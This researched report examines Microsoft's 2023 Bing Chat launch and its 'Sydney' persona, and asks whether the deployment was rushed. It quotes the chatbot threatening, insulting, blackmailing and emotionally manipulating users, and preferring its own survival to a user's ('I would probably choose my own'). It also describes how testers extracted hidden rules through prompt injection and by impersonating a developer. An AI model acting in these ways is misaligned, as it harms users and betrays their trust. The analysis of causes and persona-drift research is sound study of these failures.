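# Microsoft's February 2023 Bing Chat launch and the "Sydney" persona as evidence of rushed deployment

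## What was Bing Chat, and how did it come to be launched?

Bing Chat was a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. It ran on a language model from OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT ten weeks earlier, and it answered questions conversationally, using live search results. Within days, users published conversations in which the chatbot threatened them, insulted them or tried to manipulate them, often under the name "Sydney", Microsoft's internal code name for it. Microsoft limited how long conversations could be but kept the product running. In November 2023 it renamed Bing Chat as Copilot, and the product is still in use under that name.

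AI-risk pessimists, who think advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe on its present course, cited the episode as proof that competition between companies overrides caution. To judge that claim, readers need to know roughly how the product worked, how long Microsoft had been building it, and exactly what the company released to the public.

### How a chatbot of this kind works

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a vast quantity of writing, repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside it so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. To produce a reply, the trained program predicts the next word or piece of a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. This procedure does not in itself favour politeness or truth. The most likely continuation of a text is more of the same kind, whether the text is an encyclopaedia article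 or a quarrel.

Developers have two main ways of turning such a program into an assistant. The first, fine-tuning from human feedback, changes the model itself. People rate or compare sample answers, and the developers train a second program to predict those ratings, then adjust the language model towards answers predicted to rate well. Much of ChatGPT's even tone came from this training.

A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the operator places ahead of the conversation. It does not change the model itself, but the reply has to follow on from the instructions as well as from the user's words. Microsoft called its version the metaprompt. The one for Bing Chat told the model that it was the chat mode of Bing search, addressed it as Sydney, and told it not to disclose that name. A company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, which makes it a convenient but weak tool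 for repairs. A language model does not execute the instructions like code. They are part of the text it responds to, and whatever a user types later can weaken their effect.

A turn is one user message and its reply, and a session is an unbroken conversation. At every turn, the model takes the session so far as its input, including its own earlier replies. In a long session, a great deal of text that nobody at Microsoft wrote therefore influences the model's replies.

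### From Sydney to Prometheus

Microsoft and OpenAI became partners in 2019, when Microsoft began investing in OpenAI and OpenAI began running its systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to the model underlying GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. In January 2023, two weeks before the Bing launch, Microsoft announced a further multi-year investment, reportedly of $10 billion.

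Bing's own chatbots are older than the partnership. *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years* (Warren, 2023), published by The Verge two weeks after the launch, traced them to 2017. The first bots each served a particular website and used reading-comprehension software much weaker than OpenAI's models. Microsoft gradually replaced them with Sydney, a single bot that would answer general queries. A company spokeswoman quoted in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) called Sydney "an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models" and said that tests had begun in India in late 2020. During 2021, Sydney appeared to some Bing users in a small number of countries, with a notice that the chat was experimental. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of advertising and web services, later said that it had run "in several markets for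 a year" (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*).

The phrase "earlier models" fits the tests of 2020 and 2021 better than those of late 2022. Warren's sources told him that the early Sydney had far less personality until late 2022, and by November of that year a user in India had complained of abusive replies. The most likely explanation is that the underlying model had changed.

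In the summer of 2022, OpenAI showed Microsoft its next GPT model. In Microsoft's *Building the New Bing*, Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI at the company, called the model "game-changing" and much more powerful than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. But its training data ended in 2021, so on its own it could not give last night's score or today's share price, a significant problem for a search company.

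Prometheus was Microsoft's name for the system that connected Bing's search engine to OpenAI's GPT model. When a user asked a question, a component called the Bing Orchestrator used Bing and the model together to generate a series of internal search queries. Bing ran these against its web index, and the model composed its answer from the results and the conversation, a method engineers call grounding. Prometheus inserted citations into the sentences so that users could check them, and attached any ready-made Bing answers on weather, sport or stocks. Microsoft's launch announcement called Prometheus a "collection of capabilities and techniques", while Ribas, two weeks later, called it an AI model. The first description is more helpful, since the conversational ability came from OpenAI's model and Prometheus supplied that model with current information.

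Ribas presented grounding as a way of "reducing inaccuracies", and there is no obvious reason why search results should make a chatbot better-mannered. Grounding may even have made good behavior harder to achieve, because anything people published about Bing Chat could now reach the model as a search result during a conversation.

Microsoft's engineers also disagreed about where to put the new answers. Some wanted to show the generated answer on the ordinary results page, where it would compete with the other results. Others saw a chance to replace searching with conversation. According to Microsoft's Ribas, each camp argued from the queries that suited it, the first from people looking for a particular website and the second from people planning a trip or comparing products. The designers settled on both, and let users switch between a search mode and a separate chat mode. The failures that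 made Bing Chat notorious came from long conversations, and a single generated answer on a results page would have created much less opportunity for them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it passed 100 million users in about two months. Microsoft announced Bing Chat on 7 February. Its engineers had known the new model since the summer, and Ribas wrote of "several months in the lab" before the launch, so Microsoft did not put Bing Chat together in the ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. It is unclear whether events after November shortened the final stage of the work. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Warren's sources said that Microsoft had brought its event forward because of this.

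### What Microsoft released on 7 February

Microsoft (2023) announced a "limited preview" for desktop computers in *Reinventing search with a new AI-powered Microsoft Bing and Edge*. Anyone could try sample queries on Bing.com, but people had to join a waitlist to ask the chatbot their own questions. Microsoft moved them up the list if they made Bing and its browser, Edge, their default settings and installed the Bing app. The waitlist was thus both a safety measure and a marketing device. Microsoft said at launch that it would extend the preview to millions of people "in the coming weeks", with a mobile version soon after.

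In its announcement, Microsoft described the model only as a "next-generation" OpenAI model, more powerful than ChatGPT and "customized specifically for search". It did not explain the customisation or say whether the model had gone through the same kind of fine-tuning as ChatGPT. When The Verge asked if the model was GPT-4, neither Microsoft nor OpenAI would say. On 14 March, the day OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi wrote that anyone who had used the Bing preview in the previous five weeks had already used an early version of GPT-4. GeekWire remarked that people had largely assumed this.

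Bing Chat was the first product to put GPT-4 into wide public use, but its users had no official confirmation of this for five weeks. It ran an early version of the model, so its faults were not necessarily faults of the version OpenAI released in March.

Microsoft said in the announcement that it and OpenAI had put safeguards in place against harmful content, and that their teams were working on problems including misinformation, content blocking, data safety and discriminatory material. The list did not include insults or threats from the chatbot, unless they count as harmful content. Microsoft also said it wanted the product in real-world use to get "critical feedback" for improving its models.

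The limited preview grew quickly. Microsoft said that a million people joined the waitlist in the first 48 hours. After a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* described the testers as "a select set of people in over 169 countries". On 22 February, Microsoft's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* reported that the company had admitted more than one million people from the waitlist and was adding the chatbot to its mobile apps and to Skype, its calling service. In early March, Mehdi wrote of "millions of active users" of the preview, about a third of them new to Bing, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reported from the same post that people had used the chatbot some 45 million times since the launch. Microsoft ended the waitlist on 4 May.

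These are Microsoft's own figures and need careful reading. The 100 million daily users it also announced in March were users of Bing as a whole, most of whom may never have opened the chat. Microsoft twice reported that 71% of testers had given the new Bing a "thumbs up", but both times the rating was for search and generated answers, so it tells us little about how the chatbot behaved in conversation. Only the number of people admitted bears on whether the launch was rushed. A million people in two weeks is a small fraction of Bing's users, but a very large group on which to test a system whose failures are still unknown.

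### Why search was worth the risk

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called search the largest category of software when he presented the new Bing. In its announcement, Microsoft said people made 10 billion searches a day and estimated that half went unanswered because people were asking complicated questions of a tool designed for finding websites. Microsoft didn't explain how it reached that estimate, but the故 figure shows what the company thought it could offer investors and advertisers. On launch day, its chief financial officer held a conference call for investors, and the announcement included a link for advertisers.

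Microsoft had more to gain from a search chatbot than Google did, and less to lose. A month after the launch, Engadget's *Microsoft says Bing has crossed 100 million daily active users* quoted Mehdi calling Bing "a small, low, single digit share player". Google dominated the market and made most of its revenue from advertising, mainly from advertisements beside search results. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives the user less reason to look through a page of links and see the advertisements around them. ChatGPT had made that threat concrete for Google. It also gave Microsoft an opportunity, perhaps the best it had ever had in search, that would shrink as soon as Google had a good chatbot too.

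So Microsoft had a motive to hurry, but that alone is not evidence that it did, let alone that it gave up safety work to do so.

### What would make the launch "rushed"

A launch is rushed, in the sense that matters for the pessimists' argument, if the company releases a product before dealing with faults that it knows of or could readily discover, and does so to launch earlier. An embarrassing failure after the launch is not enough to show this, since some faults appear only in use. Microsoft made this argument within ten days, when it wrote of Bing Chat that "this can't be done solely in the lab", and Ribas added that his team had learned more from two weeks of real users than from months of internal work. Releasing a system in stages so that public use exposes its faults is called iterative deployment. If ordinary testing really could not have revealed Sydney's behaviour, the February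 preview was iterative deployment working more or less as intended, however unpleasant it was for users. That defence fails if a tester could have produced the same behaviour in an evening, or if Microsoft already had reports of it.

The launch date matters separately from the fault itself, because haste and carelessness have different remedies. If Microsoft would have missed the fault even with another six months, it was careless rather than rushed. Pessimists go further and claim that competition caused the haste. They see Bing Chat as an example of race dynamics, the incentive for rivals to cut safety work because each fears that the other will release first. The episode supports them only if Microsoft released a chatbot with faults that it knew of or could easily have found, did so to gain time, and needed that time because of a competitor. Did all of that happen in February 2023, and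 if so, how much does one search engine's chatbot tell us about how companies will treat more dangerous systems?

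## What did Bing Chat say to its users?

The first faults people found were factual errors in Microsoft's own launch demonstration. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) recounted in *Bing* that Dmitri Brereton checked the answers and found that Bing Chat had invented many of the figures in a comparison of the clothing companies Gap and Lululemon. For example, it gave Lululemon's diluted earnings per share as $1.65, when the real figure was $2.00. It also recommended a bar in Mexico City without mentioning that the bar was among the city's oldest gay bars, though this is more an omission than an error. One of Brereton's corrections was wrong. He said that a vacuum cleaner Bing Chat had criticised for its short cord was cordless, but Willison later added that a corded version exists.

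Microsoft could have caught the errors before showing them to the press because, according to Thurrott's *Liar*, the presenter, Yusuf Mehdi, replayed prepared videos of Bing Chat instead of querying it live. Still, language models are known to invent figures, and Microsoft had acknowledged that the product would get some facts wrong, as an Associated Press (AP) story on the website of NBC DFW, a Texas television station, noted. But Microsoft had not warned of insults and threats, and users began to post examples of both within a week.

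### The hidden rules

Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, extracted the metaprompt, Sydney's list of rules, within two days of the launch. He used prompt injection, typing a message that the model treats as overriding the operator's instructions. Willison (2023) quoted parts of the list on 9 February, including a rule that Sydney must refuse to show anyone its rules. On the same day Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, got the same list by claiming to be a developer at OpenAI. An account in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, treated this as independent confirmation that the model had not made the list up. Microsoft later confirmed that the list was genuine.

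Both men had set out to break the rules, and the chatbot did not threaten either of them at this stage. But the leak became news, and Bing Chat could find the coverage whenever someone asked about the leak or about von Hagen.

### Quarrels and threats

Bing Chat's best-known quarrel began on 12 February, when a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing (in Blackpool, England, according to the AI Incident Database). Bing Chat replied that the film was not out yet and would open on 16 December 2022. When the user asked for the date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023. The user pointed out that December 2022 was in the past, and Bing Chat then claimed that the current year was 2022. It suggested that the user's phone, which showed 2023, might have a virus. As the user kept correcting it, the replies became accusatory ("You are wasting my time and yours").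 The last one told the user to apologise, drop the argument or start again "with a better attitude", and the screen offered a button with a ready-made apology.

The user typed nothing rude in Willison's extracts. The screenshots came from an anonymous account, and Willison at first suspected a prank. He decided they were probably real because they resembled other people's exchanges and the account's history looked like that of an ordinary Reddit user. His judgement is reasonable but not proof, and the same caution applies to most of the material from Reddit.

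Another Reddit user, yaosio, asked whether Bing Chat could remember their previous session. It claimed that it could, but produced an empty box as the record. When the user pointed this out, it began to lament its lost memories repetitively. The user asked how forgetting made it feel, and it wrote that it felt "sad and scared". When the user explained that its designers had made it this way, it replied, "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" The user had brought up feelings, but only after Bing Chat made the false claim about memory in answer to a plain question. Bing Chat made the same claim more aggressively to Adam Desrosiers. According to *AI #1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's roundup of that week's exchanges, it summarised conversations with Desrosiers from Halloween and Christmas, before he could have used it, and told him that he did not know a story he had written.

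On 14 February von Hagen asked Bing Chat for its opinion of him. In the exchange, which Willison reproduced, he also asked whether protecting its rules from him was more important than not harming him. Bing Chat searched the web for his name, found his posts about the leak and answered, "My rules are more important than not harming you." It added that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first", and threatened to report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. The first of these statements, the most quoted, answered a loaded question, since von Hagen had posed the choice between rules and harm, but he had not asked for the threat to report him. That threat probably came in the first turn, because the reply opened with "Hello, this is Bing", an introduction that the leaked rules reserved for the start of a conversation.

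Von Hagen evidently repeated the experiment, because the published replies differ. In the reply quoted by TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*, Bing Chat called him talented and adventurous, but also a potential threat. Tangermann, in *Microsoft’s Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*, quoted a harsher reply, in which Bing Chat compared his survival with its own and wrote, "I would probably choose my own." gHacks' *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to expose personal info* reported that Bing Chat asked, "Do you really want to test me?" after threatening to block his access, report him as a cybercriminal and publish his personal information if he made further attempts.

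Other users showed Bing Chat press reports about itself. The timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* includes a 14 February Ars Technica story on what happened when the chatbot was shown one of the site's articles. Mowshowitz collected similar exchanges, in which Bing Chat dismissed an article about itself as a hoax. It also called the author of a prompt injection attack its enemy, then called the user who had asked about him an enemy too.

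On 15 February, The Verge's *Microsoft's Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar* reported that Bing Chat had told one of the site's writers that it had spied on Microsoft's developers through their laptop webcams. Dazed, a culture magazine, attributed the claim to a "gossipy" version of the chatbot, which also claimed to have hacked the developers' devices. Mowshowitz thought the writer had clearly primed the chatbot. TIME noted that there was no evidence for the claim, and it is best read as fiction that a user had prompted.

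On 16 February Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording in which Bing Chat wrote, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you," and made similar threats before the message was deleted and replaced with a stock refusal. The recording makes this one of the better-documented threats, but TIME's account does not include what Lazar had typed to prompt it. The deletion shows that Microsoft had a filter that flagged the message as unacceptable, but only after the user had been able to read it.

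Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at AP, received the harshest insults. AP published his story on 17 February. According to Fortune (2023), Bing Chat first complained of unflattering news coverage, then denied having made any errors, then accused him of spreading falsehoods and finally compared him to Hitler and Pol Pot. It called him "one of the most evil and worst people in history", mocked his face and teeth, and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s. In *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Allyn (2023) wrote that Bing Chat turned hostile when O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should shut it down because of its inaccuracies. A customer who had received a wrong answer might well ask the same pointed question. AP did not publish the full conversation, so outsiders cannot check what else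 he typed.

Microsoft described these replies as having a "style we didn't intend". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told AP that it was "disingenuous" to treat the failures as a matter of tone. He was right, at least about this case, because a friendlier tone would not have made a false accusation of murder true.

### Two hours with Kevin Roose

The New York Times published the complete transcript of a two-hour conversation that Kevin Roose, one of its technology columnists, had with Bing Chat on the evening of 14 February. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that he had started it after seeing screenshots from people who were testing the chatbot's limits. His column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), summarises the conversation, but the transcript shows more clearly who was directing it.

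In his first 14 messages, Roose asked about the chatbot's code name, rules and wishes, and got mostly bland answers. It refused to show him the rules and wrote that it felt good about them. In his 15th message, he introduced the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people hide. Bing Chat summarised Jung from search results and replied that it did not know whether it had a shadow self. Roose asked it to try anyway and to be "as unfiltered as possible". Bing Chat then reminded him that "this is not the real me" and wrote, for the first time, that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive. The newspaper put "I Want to Be Alive" in the headline of the transcript, although this was among the lines that Roose had most clearly prompted.

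Roose next asked what destructive acts would satisfy this shadow self. Bing Chat listed some, including hacking and spreading propaganda, before the text vanished. When he asked for the list again, it refused and asked to talk about something else. He rephrased the question as a hypothetical and received a new list. When he asked for something darker, it wrote about making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes, and the filter removed that too. Bing Chat asked again to change the subject. Nearly all the pressure up to this point had come from Roose, and when he asked it "as a friend, to keep going", it called him pushy and manipulative and told him to leave it alone.

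Roose apologised, asked whether they could be friends and moved on to easier questions. Bing Chat made up names for some engineers who had worked on it, and Roose agreed that these people treated it unfairly. After they again discussed what it could do without rules, it asked whether he trusted and liked it, and he said he did. It offered to tell him a secret, and he asked for "something you've never told anyone". In reply to his 44th message, it wrote that it was Sydney and was in love with him. Roose wrote in his column that this came "out of nowhere", which slightly understates his own part. He had invited intimacy and asked for a secret, though not for a declaration of love.

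Roose is harder to blame for what the chatbot said next. He prolonged the subject of love by asking why it loved him and whether it had an ulterior motive, but then he tried to move on. He asked about its new role in Bing, and it replied that it hated the role and loved only him. He wrote that he was getting uncomfortable and wanted to change the topic. It agreed and apologised, but returned to love in the same reply. When he mentioned that he was married, it told him that he did not love his spouse and that their Valentine's Day dinner that evening had been boring. He brought up films and then programming languages, and each time it returned to love. When he asked for help buying a rake, it finally gave ordinary shopping advice. It then asked whether he wanted to talk about something else. He replied, "no, but i get the feeling you do", and the conversation ended with another declaration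 of love.

In the heading to his account of the transcript, Mowshowitz accused Roose of lying to his source and manipulating it. That criticism is fair for the dark fantasies, which Roose requested repeatedly despite several refusals, so they are weak evidence of a fault in the product. The passage about his marriage is much stronger evidence, because the search assistant kept pressing Roose after he had plainly told it he was uncomfortable.

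### Provoked and unprovoked

The table sorts the exchanges by type of output and by the user's role. Hostile outputs insult or threaten the user. Manipulative outputs pressure the user to doubt something true or to feel something for the chatbot. Unstable outputs are distressed, contradictory or fantastical statements by the chatbot about itself. These labels describe only the text and do not imply that the chatbot has or lacks a mind.

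| Exchange | Kind of output | The user's part |
|---|---|---|
| Year and *Avatar*, 12 February | Hostile, manipulative | Ordinary use: asked for cinema times, then corrected a mistake |
| Lost memories, by 15 February | Unstable | Ordinary question at first, then a question about feelings |
| Von Hagen, from 14 February | Hostile | Probing: set its rules against his safety |
| Roose before the declaration, 14 February | Unstable, briefly hostile | Probing: asked for a dark persona and persisted |
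| Roose after the declaration, 14 February | Manipulative | Tried repeatedly to change the subject |
| The Verge's webcam story, 15 February | Unstable | Probing: drew out a gossiping persona |
| Lazar, 16 February | Hostile | Unclear |
| AP, 17 February | Hostile | Reporter's test, using questions that a dissatisfied user might ask |

Only the *Avatar* quarrel began with an everyday request and turned hostile without the user encouraging it. One anonymous set of screenshots is weak evidence for a general claim, but the AP exchange and the second half of Roose's conversation provide similar evidence. In all three, the user had disagreed with the chatbot or turned it down, both of which ordinary customers often do.

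### How common it was

Screenshots cannot show how often this happened, since few people post a chatbot's competent answers. The popular ones also encouraged imitation. Roose began his conversation after seeing other people's screenshots, and The Verge remarked that plenty of people were enjoying the spectacle. In its post on the first week, Microsoft said people were using the chat for "social entertainment", which it had not fully foreseen.

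Microsoft maintained that the failures were rare. Mehdi told Allyn that they were "literally a handful of examples out of many, many thousands". By then, a million people had joined the preview. After the first week, Microsoft said the problem occurred in sessions of 15 or more questions and assured testers that "most of you won't run into it". On 17 February it reported that the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages; Roose's had 122, counting both sides.

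These figures are believable but less reassuring than they look. If 100,000 people had held one conversation each, 1% would mean a thousand very long conversations. The 15-question threshold is also doubtful. The threat to von Hagen apparently came in the first turn, and Willison's highlights of the *Avatar* quarrel include only about a dozen user messages, though he may have left some out.

Later figures reveal little about how common hostile replies were. Mehdi's *The New Bing and Edge* gave an average of roughly three chats per session for the first month. With 45 million chats, that is about 15 million sessions. If one session in 100,000 had gone badly, there would have been 150 bad ones, many more than became famous. But Microsoft had limited sessions to five turns from 17 February, so the average reveals little about the ten days before that. Neither does Mikhail Parakhin's remark in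 September 2023, reported by Search Engine Roundtable, that "nobody hits 30" turns. The 71% "thumbs up" figure doesn't show that hostile replies were rare, since a product can please most of its users while threatening a few of them. Measuring how common they were would require a count of hostile replies, which Microsoft does not appear to have published.

The evidence is better on how easily a determined person could get such replies. Within ten days of the launch, reporters from AP, The Verge and The New York Times had all done it, and Allyn said that many testers, himself included, had had strange experiences. It sometimes took work, as it did for Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. He produced a hostile persona called Venom by asking the chatbot to imagine an AI that was its opposite. Mowshowitz relates that Thompson found a search result tended to bring back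 the ordinary Bing, and that he sometimes had to start again. A user had a good chance of encountering Sydney after an evening of trying, but would probably never have done so just by looking things up.

### What harm it did

The published cases contain no physical injury, financial loss or breach of privacy. Bing Chat could search the web and write text, but it could not carry out its threats. Microsoft listed sending email among the features that testers were still requesting after the first week. Von Hagen told TIME that he did not feel personally at risk, though he was "scared in the long term". Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023), a blog post from the same month, doubted that the wild conversations or the wrong answers had caused any harm, and noted that Microsoft had clearly labelled the product as a beta.

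The AI Incident Database's entry on the threats, *Incident 503*, lists von Hagen, Lazar, Bing Chat's users, Microsoft and OpenAI as allegedly harmed. The only effects on users that anyone described in detail were emotional. Roose had trouble sleeping after his conversation, and O'Brien told NPR that a person could understand how the program worked and still be "deeply unsettled" by it.

Both men write about technology for a living and knew they were talking to a language model. Most of the other users who published their conversations were hobbyists, students or journalists, many of them looking for odd behaviour. All these users were well placed to expose the chatbot's faults, but their reactions are a poor guide to how a lonely or distressed person would have taken the same messages.

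## Why did the chatbot behave this way, and would more testing have shown it?

Microsoft and OpenAI have not published the model behind Bing Chat, its training record or its conversation logs, so every explanation of Sydney is an inference from transcripts, remarks by people who worked on the product, or experiments on other models. A full explanation has to cover why conversations went wrong at all, when ChatGPT's mostly did not, and why they got worse once they had begun to go wrong.

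### Long conversations and borrowed tone

After the first week, Microsoft wrote that the model could lose track of which question it was answering in long sessions, and that it sometimes reflected users' tone. By April the company was calling the problem "conversational drift". *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's paper on its safety work, listed the model's inputs at each turn as the user's message, the recent conversation, the metaprompt and the top search results.

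That list suggests why length would matter. The metaprompt stays the same size while the conversation grows, so Microsoft's instructions make up a shrinking share of the text the model has to continue. The word "recent" may also mean that the oldest turns, including the user's first question, eventually dropped out.

Microsoft's account fits the second half of Roose's conversation, when the chatbot kept returning to love after he had changed the subject, but not the threat to von Hagen, which apparently came in the first reply. The idea that the chatbot copied its users' tone doesn't explain much about the *Avatar* quarrel either, because the user was not rude. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where many writers worry about AI risk, argued that most of the published prompts resembled things one might say to upset a person without being openly aggressive. Some do, but the *Avatar*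 user was only correcting the chatbot about what year it was.

### How a quarrel feeds itself

The *Avatar* quarrel shows how a hostile tone can build up without any hostility from the user. Nobody outside Microsoft has seen the exact text the model received, so the reconstruction below relies on the published screenshots and Microsoft's list of inputs.

At the start, the model's input contained the metaprompt, the question about cinema times and any results from Bing's search. Its answer, that the film would open in December 2022, was wrong but not unfriendly. The mistake probably occurred because the model's training data ended in 2021, when that date was still in the future.

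But that answer was now part of the text the model was continuing. When the user asked for the date, Bing Chat gave it correctly, so it had said both that December 2022 was in the future and that it was February 2023. The user pointed out the contradiction. People who are corrected sometimes admit the mistake and sometimes defend it, so either reply would have been plausible, and the model's training determines which is more likely. Bing Chat defended the mistake by claiming that the year was 2022.

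From then on, the text showed a speaker who stuck to its claims when corrected. Each further correction made the conversation look more like an argument, and written arguments tend to continue. The suggestion that the user's phone had a virus reconciled the false date with the evidence against it. The complaint about wasted time made another complaint more likely. By the last reply, which demanded an apology, a polite admission of error would have been out of character for the speaker in the text.

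The model could behave this way without holding a grudge or having any memory beyond the text of the conversation. Clearing that text ended the quarrel, and Microsoft told users to click a broom icon to clear the context "so the model won't get confused".

This mechanism explains the escalation much better than Bing Chat's initial refusal to accept correction. ChatGPT also predicts each reply from the conversation so far, but it usually apologised when users corrected it, so something else made Bing Chat more likely to defend its mistakes.

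### Why ChatGPT was different

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that Bing Chat and ChatGPT were "basically close siblings", yet one of them "went off the rails really fast". Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, suspected poor fine-tuning. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a widely read LessWrong post of February 2023, he also raised what he called "the scary hypothesis", that such failures are harder to remove from larger models. No comparable run of threats followed when OpenAI put GPT-4 into ChatGPT in March 2023, which counts against size as the whole explanation.

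The most influential explanation came from Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, in the comments on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. He conjectured that Sydney was a GPT-4 model "developed in a hurry", which Microsoft had fine-tuned on sample dialogues without the human-feedback training that ChatGPT had received. Willison, who said that this matched some of his own suspicions, quoted Branwen's proposed reason, which was that OpenAI would not have shared "the crown jewels of years of user feedback". A model trained only to imitate sample dialogues has learned what good replies look like when a conversation is going well. Training on human feedback also penalises bad replies, including those to annoyed users if the raters hold such conversations.

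Branwen was right about GPT-4, although he also passed on an anonymous tip that the model was something else. His evidence about the fine-tuning is weaker. He noted that Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering for Prometheus, had described the training at the launch without mentioning anything like ChatGPT's, but launch presentations leave out a great deal. Sydney's readiness to argue is better evidence that its training differed from ChatGPT's. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that researchers generally trace chatbots' habit of agreeing with their users to training on human feedback. Sydney showed little of that habit once an argument had started.

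He later declared the conjecture confirmed, citing as further proof a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing to integrate its technology without training it more. The warning supports the view that the model needed more training, but it does not establish which kind was missing or that Microsoft had skipped human feedback altogether. Another commenter suggested that Microsoft had used human feedback but chosen a bad character to reward, and the evidence cannot rule this out. The best available explanation for the contrast between Bing Chat and ChatGPT is that Bing Chat had less human-feedback training, or a different kind, but the claim that it had none remains a conjecture.

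Branwen also guessed that the emotional style might have come from training the new model on conversations with Microsoft's other chatbots. Microsoft had run chatbots for years, including Xiaoice, which young people in China used heavily for small talk. Such training would explain the emoji and the chattiness, but nobody has produced evidence that it happened.

### A secret name and a search engine

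The metaprompt, with its secret name and its rules, was also text for the model to continue, and some of it resurfaced in the chatbot's replies. Commenters on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* noticed that Bing Chat described its prompt as "confidential and permanent" even when permanence was irrelevant to the question. One of them thought that instructions to resist manipulation might have contributed to the aggression. The threat to von Hagen fits this idea, since it defended "my rules". Roose's conversation fits it too. When he asked for something the chatbot had never told anyone, the reply included the declaration of love and the name Sydney, the only secret of that kind that the metaprompt had supplied.

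Branwen warned against relying on the details of the leaked rules. A Microsoft manager had said that the leaked versions left out large parts of the real prompt, including sample conversations, and Branwen pointed out that the leaks also mentioned abilities Sydney could not have had. Microsoft confirmed that the rules were genuine, but not that every published line was accurate. The metaprompt probably influenced what Sydney was hostile about, but it is less likely to have caused the hostility, because an instruction to keep a name confidential would not normally make a well-trained assistant threaten people.

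Search results gave the model more material for the Sydney persona. Once a search had returned von Hagen's posts about the leak, the model had to write the next line for a character who had just read about an enemy. Press coverage of the threats then gave later searches more to find. Branwen called this a loop, in which articles about Sydney preserved the persona outside the model and supplied it again whenever a search returned them.

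The Sydney persona did not depend on the search loop, although the loop was real. A user in India had complained of abusive replies in November 2022, before the leak and before there was any coverage for the chatbot to find. When the chatbot declared its love for Roose, it was not answering a question about the news. Search mostly explains why the chatbot's threats were so specific and why it threatened people who had written about it.

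### Acting out a character

Several writers preferred a more general explanation, that a language model continues whatever character the text suggests. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk on his blog Cold Takes, guessed that Bing Chat was "acting out a kind of story it's seen before". He thought this was more likely than it having developed its own goals. Fiction and news contain many stories about resentful machines and jealous lovers, and asking a chatbot about its shadow self comes close to requesting one.

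Karnofsky's view is compatible with everything above. Fine-tuning determines how firmly the model keeps to the character of a helpful assistant, while the metaprompt, the search results and the user's messages suggest other characters. But Karnofsky's view alone predicts too little, because a model that simply followed cues would have become a different character for each user. One commenter in the LessWrong thread thought the hostile replies were unusually consistent in flavour, and wrote that people were poking Bing Chat rather than programming it. On that view, Bing Chat had an "attractor", a pattern of defensive behaviour that very different conversations tended towards. The evidence in 2023 was screenshots that people had chosen for their strangeness, and that selection would make almost any chatbot look consistent. Researchers have since tested the idea properly on other models.

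### What later experiments found

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published work on "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that correspond to character traits. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) built on this work and summarised it as showing that fine-tuning can shift a model's character along these directions, often unexpectedly. This makes it more plausible that a different training process gave Bing Chat a different temperament without anyone at Microsoft intending it.

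Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose weights anyone can download. They instructed each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its activations. Then they subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the model's ordinary assistant behaviour. The result, the "Assistant Axis", measures how close a model is to its usual persona at any moment. When they pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models more readily claimed to be someone else, and a strong push often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

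To see whether models move along the axis by themselves, the team had another AI system play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding or writing. They drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, although the simulated users were not trying to break any rules. The messages that caused drift included demands that the model reflect on its own nature. In one, the simulated user accused the model of performing an "I'm constrained by my training" routine. Roose asked for the same kind of reflection with his questions about rules and a shadow self.

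Drift also made bad behaviour more likely. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a role, measured its position on the axis, and then asked a harmful question. The further the model was from the assistant end, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with moderate correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role itself also mattered. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant end, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

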